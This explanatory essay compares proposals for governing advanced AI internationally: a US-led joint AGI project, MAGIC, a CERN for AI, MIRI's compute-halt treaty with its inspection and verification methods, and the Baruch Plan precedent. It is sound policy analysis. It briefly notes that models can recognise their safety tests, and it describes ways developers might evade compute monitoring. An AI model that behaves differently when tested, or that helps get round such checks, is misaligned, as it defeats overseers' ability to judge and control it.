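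The nine founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could also invest, but would have no vote.

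Members could not train a model with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved and could verify that the model would not learn to automate AI research. The largest training runs probably passed about a tenth of this limit in 2025, and the project could change the limit as software improved. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. MacAskill admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks a decisive lead would make it easier to stop and start development.

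The project would also be very expensive. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Since founders would invest in proportion to their shares, a $1 trillion budget would require $520 billion from the United States and $150 billion from the other eight founders together.

Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably obeyed the training limit and did not attack its members. They could buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products, and the members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries in good standing would also share 10% of the project's equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03% of the equity from the equal half. India, with almost 18% of the world's people, would get about another 0.9%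 from the half divided by population. A country that broke the rules would lose these benefits, and the members would cut it off from trade in AI.

### Who would win a vote

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would together hold 15%, an average of less than 2% each. Countries in good standing would share 10%, and new investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones would need two-thirds. These major decisions would include limits on what the AI may obey, when to use or release a model, who is in good standing, and any change to the treaty.

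If all the equity carried votes, the results would be as follows.

| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Barely passes |
| The United States and the buyers of the 23% | 75% | Passes | Passes under the draft treaty |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

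The United States could therefore make every ordinary decision alone and block every major one. The founders' combined 67% is only a third of a percentage point more than a major decision requires, so they could make one only if all nine agreed or they found support elsewhere.

In MacAskill's summary, two-thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty omits this safeguard. Under the draft, the United States could make major decisions, including rewriting the treaty, without the support of any other founder if newer members supplied another 14.7% of the votes.

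Equity without votes makes the omission more serious. Companies could buy some of the 23%, and the treaty is unclear about whether countries that have not joined could vote with their share of the 10%. If just 22% of the equity carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78 points, which is exactly two-thirds. It could then make every major decision alone unless the treaty counted the missing votes as votes against. The founders' rule would prevent this and should be in any treaty that the other eight sign.

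### Locks and kill switches

Voting rules would be useless if the United States could just take the AI. The project would therefore encrypt the model weights and split the key among the nine founders so that at least six would have to cooperate to unlock them. It could split the key using Shamir's Secret Sharing. Two points determine a straight line. If the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, anyone who knows two points on the line can find the key, but someone who knows only one learns nothing about it. With a curve that takes six points to determine, six members would be needed.

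The founders would have equal control over the key, though not equal votes. Unlocking the weights would take any six of them, with or without the United States. But encryption protects stored weights better than weights in use. A government that seized a data centre while the model was running might be able to copy the model, and half of the project's computers would be in the United States.

The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. These would deter an American takeover, provided American troops could not disable them first. If any leader could use them alone, they would make harmful mistakes more likely. If each of nine leaders independently had a 5% chance of wrongly shutting down the project in a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be 37%.

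MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse such switches, and he mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips. If the eight allies owned half the chips and destroyed them, the United States would still have the other half, so this might delay a takeover but would not prevent it.

### The promise to renegotiate

Like the original Intelsat, the project would begin with an interim agreement. The members would have to settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's smaller members accepted their early terms partly because everyone expected America's technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen their position later. AGI could instead widen that lead, so America's allies would do better to insist on permanent terms, or at least a guaranteed share of control, before the project built AGI.

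Other countries would have their best chance to bargain early, while the United States still depended on them. The Netherlands could refuse to supply the machines that print advanced chips, for example, or several democracies could threaten to build a rival AGI, as Europeans once built Airbus to compete with Boeing. In return for agreeing to a joint project, the United States would gain money, talented researchers and a secure supply of chips. MacAskill concedes that many of these threats are very unlikely today. They would become more credible if governments believed an intelligence explosion was near, but he thinks American leaders are more likely to expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet.

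### MAGIC and a CERN for AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) put safety before speed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI, and would work in a highly secure facility cut off from the internet. It would first try to make provably safe versions of existing models, and move on to more capable ones only if it succeeded. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a global cap on compute, so that MAGIC's researchers would have no competitors to race against.

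Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning training runs above 10^24 operations outside MAGIC. By 2025, the largest runs had probably used more than a hundred times as much, so adopting that limit today would stop ordinary commercial development, whereas Intelsat for AGI would allow it to continue for a while. MAGIC would have to keep lowering the limit as more efficient software let developers do more with less compute. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that several independent laboratories would probably make faster progress on safety. They do not discuss whether a global ban is politically feasible.

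CERN, the European physics laboratory, has inspired another group of plans. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institution to develop trustworthy AI at a cost of €30–35 billion over three years. Some of its researchers would work in-house and others in universities and companies, and its member countries would have ultimate control. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens credit CERN's success partly to a treaty that guarantees long-term public funding and keeps it independent of companies and individual governments. They argue that the Commission has wrongly compared its AI programmes to CERN.

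Europe has so far settled for a smaller project. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to fund one project to train a frontier model. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won and plans to build an open model that works in all 24 official EU languages.

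| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | Nine democracies | A coalition that might include the United States and China | European countries and Canada |
| Frontier training elsewhere | Only with approval | Banned | Allowed |
| Main aim | AGI under a coalition's control | AI that its makers can prove safe | Trustworthy AI and a stronger European industry |

A CERN for AI would not be a monopoly, so it would do little to concentrate power. For the same reason, it could not end a race to build advanced AI, and if it succeeded, it might become another competitor.

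### Excluded powers and everyone else

China might see Intelsat for AGI as an American project with a few allies. If it joined, it would have to give up independent frontier training, which is its main protection against American dominance. It could buy at most 23% of the equity, and the United States would still make every ordinary decision. If it stayed out but obeyed the rules, the nine founders could together vote to revoke its good standing. It might prefer to race the project, steal its weights or attack it before it finished. The promise to respect China's sovereignty would be worth little unless China could enforce it, and it might be unable to do that once the project succeeded.

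Most of humanity would have very little influence. The founders have a combined population of about 760 million, or 9% of the world's total. Other countries would have to buy influence, and only those providing more than 1% of the investment would get a seat on the board of governors. India's free share would not be enough. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the plan, MacAskill admits that most of the world's population would be underrepresented. He defends the arrangement as perhaps the best that the United States would accept. A UN-led project could be more legitimate, but he thinks it would be less feasible, make more concessions to authoritarian governments and risk deadlock in the Security Council.

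Sharing control could also make the project less safe. Nine governments might take months to agree on a change to the AI's instructions, even if the engineers needed it within days. Each government would bring officials and contractors who could leak secrets. MacAskill worries that bureaucracy could cause the project to fall behind its competitors or to lose control of its AI through incompetence.

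Even a competent and well-meaning project might have no right to the power it gained. If it suddenly became able to dominate the world, everyone else would depend on its goodwill without having agreed to do so. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people who live at someone else's mercy are unfree even if that person never harms them, as with a slave who has a kind master. People also behave well partly because they need one another's help and approval, and those running the project could behave worse if they no longer needed anyone else.

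Parliaments could reduce this problem by debating and voting on the project before it began. That would give it the consent of some citizens, though not of people in countries with no say. Debates and votes would also take time, which governments might not have if AI was already improving very fast. The objection about consent applies to any project that gains such power, including a private company that wins a race without asking anyone. A coalition that had to answer to several parliaments would still be better than such a company.

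MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment. If both were true, a monopoly would bring large risks for little benefit. METR's findings on Anthropic and the alignment failures of OpenAI's recent models give some reason to doubt both claims.

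MacAskill thinks most of the benefit of a joint project would come from a monopoly on AGI and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The monopoly depends on stopping dangerous training elsewhere, and governments could agree to do that without building an AGI together.

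## A treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to stop dangerous AI training worldwide, perhaps for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty, because governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a similar moratorium and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

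MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years, so the treaty has to cover the whole world.

### Two governments in charge

The treaty's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep a register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose technical limits. The body's director-general could change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

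Other countries could join and suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them. MIRI expects American and Chinese influence, along with a rule that only members may buy AI chips freely, to bring in nearly every other country. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. It isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international nuclear inspectors under a separate agreement, and MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

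### What the treaty would ban

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability or reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The treaty therefore limits the number of computing operations used in training, and treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

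| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | More than 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10^23 | Banned |
| Either type, below those limits | More than 10^22 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Either type | Up to 10^22 | Allowed freely |

To get approval, a developer would have to show the technical body all its code and training data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before training began.

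These limits are very low. The limit for new models matches the one proposed for MAGIC, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Forethought's joint project would let outsiders use 10^27 operations, a thousand times that limit. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

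A developer's chips determine how quickly it could break the limit. MIRI measures them against the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that speed, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 operations in 29 days, and sixteen would take about five years. MIRI assumes that developers would use a faster, less precise number format, which would cut the time for sixteen chips to two years.

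The treaty would require anyone with a cluster of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to keep those chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Companies would still own their chips and could use them to run existing models. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

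### How better algorithms erode the limit

As researchers find better training methods, developers need fewer operations to build an equally capable model. Historically, that number has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continues, a legal run of 10^24 operations would, in a little over four years, match a run of 10^26 today, which is about the size of the largest in 2025. Within four years, a developer violating the treaty could also do with 16 chips what now takes 1,000.

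Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar jump could make the limit obsolete before anyone noticed.

The technical body could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which MIRI considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. MIRI would instead ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, questions whether governments could hold any fixed limit indefinitely. It proposes using the time a limit provides to study new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

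The spread of AI research agents has made a treaty harder to monitor since MIRI drafted its version. MIRI warned that if AI could do much of the work of improving AI, governments would have to monitor how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. In August 2025, it thought models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. Agents now do much of the daily research at leading companies, and many open-weight models run on fewer than 16 chips. A treaty signed today would need more intrusive monitoring than MIRI planned, or its signatories would have to accept that some banned research would continue in private.

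### Finding the chips

Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters, listing the location, type and serial numbers of the chips. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors confirmed its destruction, since someone might repair it in secret.

Inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Chips already sold are harder to track. MIRI estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If a secret project gathered 100,000 of them in one place, it could reach the limit in seven hours.

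Each H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites would probably detect a site that large from its electrical substations and waste heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use a lot of power, to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre. But 1,000 chips need less than one megawatt, and many ordinary factories use more than that.

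MIRI's timetable gives priority to the clusters that could break the limit soonest.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^24 operations at 4 × 10^14 per chip per second | Time on MIRI's faster assumption | MIRI's target for registration | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
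| 100 | 9.5 months | 4 months | Day 100 | Difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 | Very difficult |

If the authorities met these targets, they would find most clusters just before the clusters could reach the limit. The plan is weakest against a hidden cluster of around 1,000 chips, which is hard to see from space but needs only a month to produce a banned model.

Members could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site and get access within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI based the idea, has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. A veto would make the other side suspicious, and both countries would keep using their own intelligence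 agencies, but these checks are not as good as inspecting the site.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors had found a data centre, they would need to know what its chips were doing. The owner would declare each job, and inspectors would check that the description was true, that the job was legal and that the chips weren't doing anything else. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat would target whichever part of the system was easiest to fool, so good checks on declared sites would be little use if hidden sites were easy to build.

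They describe six methods, each of which could in principle provide evidence on all these points. Their assessment dates from July 2025.

| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a signed record of the programs and data it has used | Needs years of work, and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips | Needs development |
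| Sensors and repeated work | Meters estimate how much work the chips do, and trusted computers repeat parts of it | Needs development |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Ready, but depends on someone speaking up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use, but other countries may distrust the findings |

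Suppose a company says its chips spent a week running an old chatbot. Inspectors could pick a few minutes of that week at random, repeat the work on a computer they trusted and compare the results. They could also check whether the chips had used more electricity than the chatbot needed. A dishonest company might invent records that passed the first test, or hide extra work within the second test's margin of error. Researchers still have to make both tests harder to fool.

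Chips that keep their own records would be more precise, but security features on chips have often failed. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security system made by Intel. If engineers found a similar flaw in AI chips, they might be unable to fix it with an update, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust features would take two to five years to develop, and they saw little progress in the year after that estimate was published.

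Until then, the treaty would rely on on-site inspectors. They could replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones, since training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Governments could begin a halt before the technology was ready, but they would have to give up some harmless uses of AI.

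RAND's methods may also be too coarse to verify MIRI's limit. They are meant to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit, so a smaller violation could go unnoticed.

### The people who would know

A secret project's own staff may be the best source of evidence about it. The treaty would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, and would require members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. If each of 200 people on a project had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. As AI does more of the work, secret projects will need fewer people, and this safeguard will become weaker.

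MIRI also wants American and Chinese officials to interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics and to track where they work. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could watch a group of that size, but millions of other people have some training in AI. A small team with a new idea and ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

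### Many small clusters

Someone could also try to evade the treaty by spreading training across many small sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips each would have slightly more computing power than a single site with 1,000, and none would be large enough to require registration on its own. The treaty addresses this by counting chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to discover that the chips were working together.

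The slow connections between sites would make such a run less efficient, and MIRI would ban research into overcoming this problem. It would also ask governments to watch for people buying large numbers of chips. These measures would probably stop an amateur, but they are much less reliable against a government that could buy the chips through front companies and write the software in secret.

### Regulating development instead of halting it

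A less sweeping approach is to let companies keep developing advanced AI under supervision. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain both the development and deployment of advanced models in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". Such rules could, for example, require a company to test its models regularly for dangerous abilities and fix any serious problem before releasing them widely.

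Companies would have more reason to cooperate with auditors than with inspectors who had come to shut down their research. Governments might also agree to audits long before a halt. But an audit can only show that a company followed the rules, and someone still has to write rules that make AI safe. This is a serious weakness while models can recognise many of their tests and may become dangerous before training is complete. The case for audits over a halt depends on whether tests can reveal danger in time.

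A 2026 case in the United States shows why it helps to have rules ready in advance. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing two of its models to foreigners without a licence, and the company shut them down for everyone in response. One became publicly available again 18 days later. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a trusted process for evaluating such models and the lack of proportionate remedies. Regular audits could give officials better evidence and more choices.

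### Enforcing the ban by force

Under MIRI's treaty, a country accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. If a member had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

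Credible evidence can be wrong. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Under the treaty, the council would review each attack only afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A country could also be bombed for breaking the treaty's rules even if it had never joined.

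Scher and colleagues reply that force would be a last resort and that the threat of it should make attacks rare. They also think states would act in self-defence with or without a treaty, so it is better to have written limits on what they may do. Their argument is reasonable for small countries, which could not win a confrontation with both superpowers. It is much less convincing if the violator is one of the superpowers, because an attack on American or Chinese data centres could lead to nuclear war, so the treaty would last between those two only as long as both wanted it to.

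The treaty is designed to be hard to leave. A country would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. To prevent a similar outcome, MIRI suggests that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. Each country would then have to trust the other not to use the switches in a crisis.

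### Limits on research

The research ban would apply to funding, teaching and publishing as well as experiments. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent, since it made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. American courts have never settled whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech. The case against *The Progressive* over its article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

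MIRI concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but sees no other way to keep the limit on training effective. It would allow work on specific applications, such as discovering drugs or modelling the climate, as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. The boundary would be hard to draw, because a medical researcher's more efficient way to train a model that reads X-rays might work for any model. The researcher would then have to report the discovery instead of publishing it.

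The ban could also slow the research that the halt is meant to allow time for. Alignment researchers often need to train models to see how the models' behaviour changes, but a better understanding of training can also lead to better training methods. The technical body would have to decide which of these projects were worth the risk.

### The power of the monitors

A body that can find and disable the world's AI chips would be very powerful. The draft allows remote controls that would let the council switch off chips whose use it couldn't verify. The technical body would also pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. Sensitive sites such as military data centres could get less intrusive inspections, which would make it easier for the two governments to cheat together or to use AI in ways they denied to everyone else.

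Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse this system, but they think the alternative carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". If companies keep racing, they argue, between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI report, was less emphatic. It rated the risk of a harmful lock-in as medium both under a halt and if governments mostly left AI to companies, and as high if the United States built AI through a national project. The argument is therefore strongest if the race would otherwise lead to a national project or a single dominant company.

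Some safeguards would make the monitors less dangerous. Baker and colleagues suggest testing models on secure computers that report little more than whether a model passed, so that inspectors can't steal the models. They would also require several parties to approve any use of a remote switch, and would exempt small computers from monitoring. With these limits, the system would be far less intrusive than Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, because it would monitor a few thousand buildings instead of everyone on Earth.

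That difference would shrink if the research ban failed. Every improvement in algorithms would let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips, and the monitors would have to search smaller companies, then universities, and eventually homes. The halt might therefore need more surveillance the longer it lasted.

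## Whether oversight should belong to one world body

If a halt needs more surveillance the longer it lasts, somebody has to run that surveillance. In 1946 the United States proposed a single world authority to do a similar job, stopping countries from using nuclear energy to make bombs. The plan failed, and the agency that governments set up a decade later was much weaker.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. It would license and inspect less dangerous nuclear activities, and do its own research so that its staff knew at least as much as the people they inspected.

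The idea of ownership came from a report that Dean Acheson, David Lilienthal and their advisers wrote for the US government that March. They thought inspection alone would fail, because an inspector who finds a national uranium plant has to judge whether its owner wants electricity or bombs. If only the world authority may own such plants, any other plant breaks the rules, whatever its purpose. They also recommended spreading the authority's plants among many countries, so that no government could gain an overwhelming lead by seizing those on its own territory.

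Baruch added penalties for countries that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The Soviet Union had few allies at the UN and saw the veto as its main protection there. It also objected to a foreign-run authority owning part of its economy.

The two sides also disagreed about the order of steps. Under Baruch's plan, countries would accept the authority first, and the United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only once inspections and punishments were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, and work out the controls separately, with the veto intact.

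Each order required one side to make itself vulnerable first. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners its mines and stopped its own bomb programme while the United States was still armed. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed with no way of detecting the Soviet Union's secret bomb programme. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union did not consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

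The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they don't divert material to weapons. It owns no mines or enrichment plants. At first it mostly inspected what countries chose to show it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, but this requirement doesn't apply to the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. If the agency finds a violation, it can report it to the Security Council, where the same five countries have vetoes. To create the agency, governments dropped the two things that Baruch considered essential, ownership and punishment without a veto.

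Even so, it has been useful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a bomb probably explain much of the difference. The inspectors also missed a secret programme in Iraq, which became known only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991.

### How far the comparison goes

The reasoning behind ownership also applies to AI. MAGIC, the proposed sole developer of advanced AI, would have much the same role as the authority Baruch proposed. MIRI's draft treaty similarly removes the need to judge intentions, because it treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as a violation.

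The order of steps would be a problem again. If China opened its data centres to inspectors before the United States restrained its own companies, it would reveal its strengths and weaknesses and get nothing in return. But the two countries are much closer in AI than they were in nuclear weapons in 1946, so neither would have to accept permanent inferiority. They could also move in small steps, such as each opening one data centre at a time, so that a country that backed out halfway would have gained little. This approach works for buildings and chips but not for model weights, because no government can prove that it has deleted every copy of a file. The United States, by contrast, could have dismantled its bombs in front of Soviet observers.

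The comparison with the IAEA is weakest on measurement. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, and that amount doesn't shrink over time. But the computing needed to train a given AI model falls each year, so an AI agency would have to keep lowering its computing limit, and each change could reopen the dispute over where to set it.

The American government also owned its whole bomb programme in 1946. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems and sell access to them worldwide, so a world authority that wanted to own all dangerous AI would have to buy those companies or seize them. By 1946 everyone had also seen what an atomic bomb could do, while AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster. Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that durable governance of AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has clearly become worse than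 cooperating. Waiting for a crisis would be dangerous, because the world might not recover from it.

### The case for one body and the case for several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. They did not find that either centralised or decentralised governance was always better.

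A central body's greatest advantage is political power. Its rules can shape what other institutions do. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided some trade restrictions for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. A central AI body could put similar pressure on governments that would rather ignore it. That power would also make the body more harmful if a few countries or companies captured it.

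Centralisation also saves effort. A small country may have only one or two diplomats who understand AI, and they can't attend ten sets of negotiations. Pooling funds would also help, because regulators have little money. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. It puts the EU's budget for implementing and enforcing its AI Act at €1 billion, about what those companies spend in a day. However, some duplication is useful, since two bodies that test the same model can catch each other's mistakes.

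Large central bodies tend to be slow. The first round of postwar world trade talks, in 1947, involved 23 countries and took less than a year. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, involved many more countries and took over seven years. A delay that long matters far more in AI than in tariffs.

A central body can also be brittle. Its structure may become outdated as problems change, and its members may be unable to agree on a new one. If the body fails, all its functions fail at once. The United States has left the World Health Organization, and if it left a body that handled all AI oversight, the scientific work, safety standards and inspections might all stop together.

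International agreements face a dilemma of breadth against depth, because strict rules put countries off joining and rules that every country will accept are usually weak. Suppose each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a strict rule. Two governments will both accept it about 90% of the time, 20 governments will all accept it about 36% of the time, and all 193 UN members will almost never accept it. With several agreements, a few countries can accept strict rules while a larger group accepts mild ones. But developers may move to countries with mild rules, so the strict group has to include the countries where dangerous AI could be built.

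When there are several bodies, governments can take an issue to whichever one suits them, a practice called forum shopping. In the 1980s, rich countries moved negotiations over patents and copyright from a specialised UN agency to trade talks, where they had more bargaining power, and won stricter rules. Forum shopping can also break a deadlock. Supporters of a ban on landmines left a stalled UN process and had a treaty ready to sign by the end of 1997.

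Separate bodies can also work against each other. The ozone treaty encouraged manufacturers to replace one group of chemicals with others that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and its members did not agree to phase those down until 2016. Cihon, Maas and Kemp think that both forum shopping and coordination depend on how well governments design the system.

"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" concludes that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that being stuck with a bad one might be worse than having many separate bodies. AI is not a coherent set of issues, since it includes homework, hiring, weapons and superintelligence. The argument therefore supports a central body with a narrow task much better than a world regulator for everything that uses AI.

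### Different jobs for different bodies

In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sort the many proposals by function into seven models, including building scientific consensus, coordinating policy, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies and distributing benefits. Lewis Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions in more detail in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023).

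The scientific body that Ho and colleagues describe would assess what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for the climate without setting emissions limits. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, with Yoshua Bengio as a co-chair. Ho and colleagues worried that such a body would have little settled science to summarise, and that governments would try to influence its findings. Speed is also a problem, because a report that takes two years to write would describe models that nobody uses any more.

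The second proposed institution would set standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps monitor whether they comply. Aviation shows how this can work without a world police force. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits governments, while each government supervises its own airlines. The United States separately checks whether other countries' regulators meet the standards, and restricts flights by airlines from countries that fall short. In AI, countries with chips or large markets could refuse to trade with those that ignored the rules. That would put little pressure on the United States, which has many chips and a large market of its own.

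A third institution would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi helps them buy vaccines. But a model that helps a hospital may also help someone make a weapon. The last institution would bring researchers together to work on safety. It would need access to the companies' best models, and it might draw scarce safety researchers away from those companies.

These jobs need different kinds of organisation. A scientific panel should publish as much as possible, while an inspectorate has to keep secrets. An agency that distributes AI tries to get more people to use it, which may conflict with the work of restricting it. The IAEA both promotes nuclear energy and polices it. This can cause conflicts of interest, but it also gave countries a reason to let inspectors in.

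### What governments want in 2026

Support for a new world institution comes mostly from countries without the leading AI companies. The President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, with the names of leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The document called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crossed agreed levels of capability.

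By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not joined. The signatories have more influence than this suggests, because they include the Netherlands, which could cut off supplies of advanced chip-making machines. But exploring an institution is a very small commitment, and none of the signatories offered to cut off supplies to anyone.

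Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, along with six other countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither superpower signed, nor did Google. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers committed to having ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish the results of their evaluations in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. The wording on institutions was weaker than in September, and the signatories saw value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" but did not mention a new institution.

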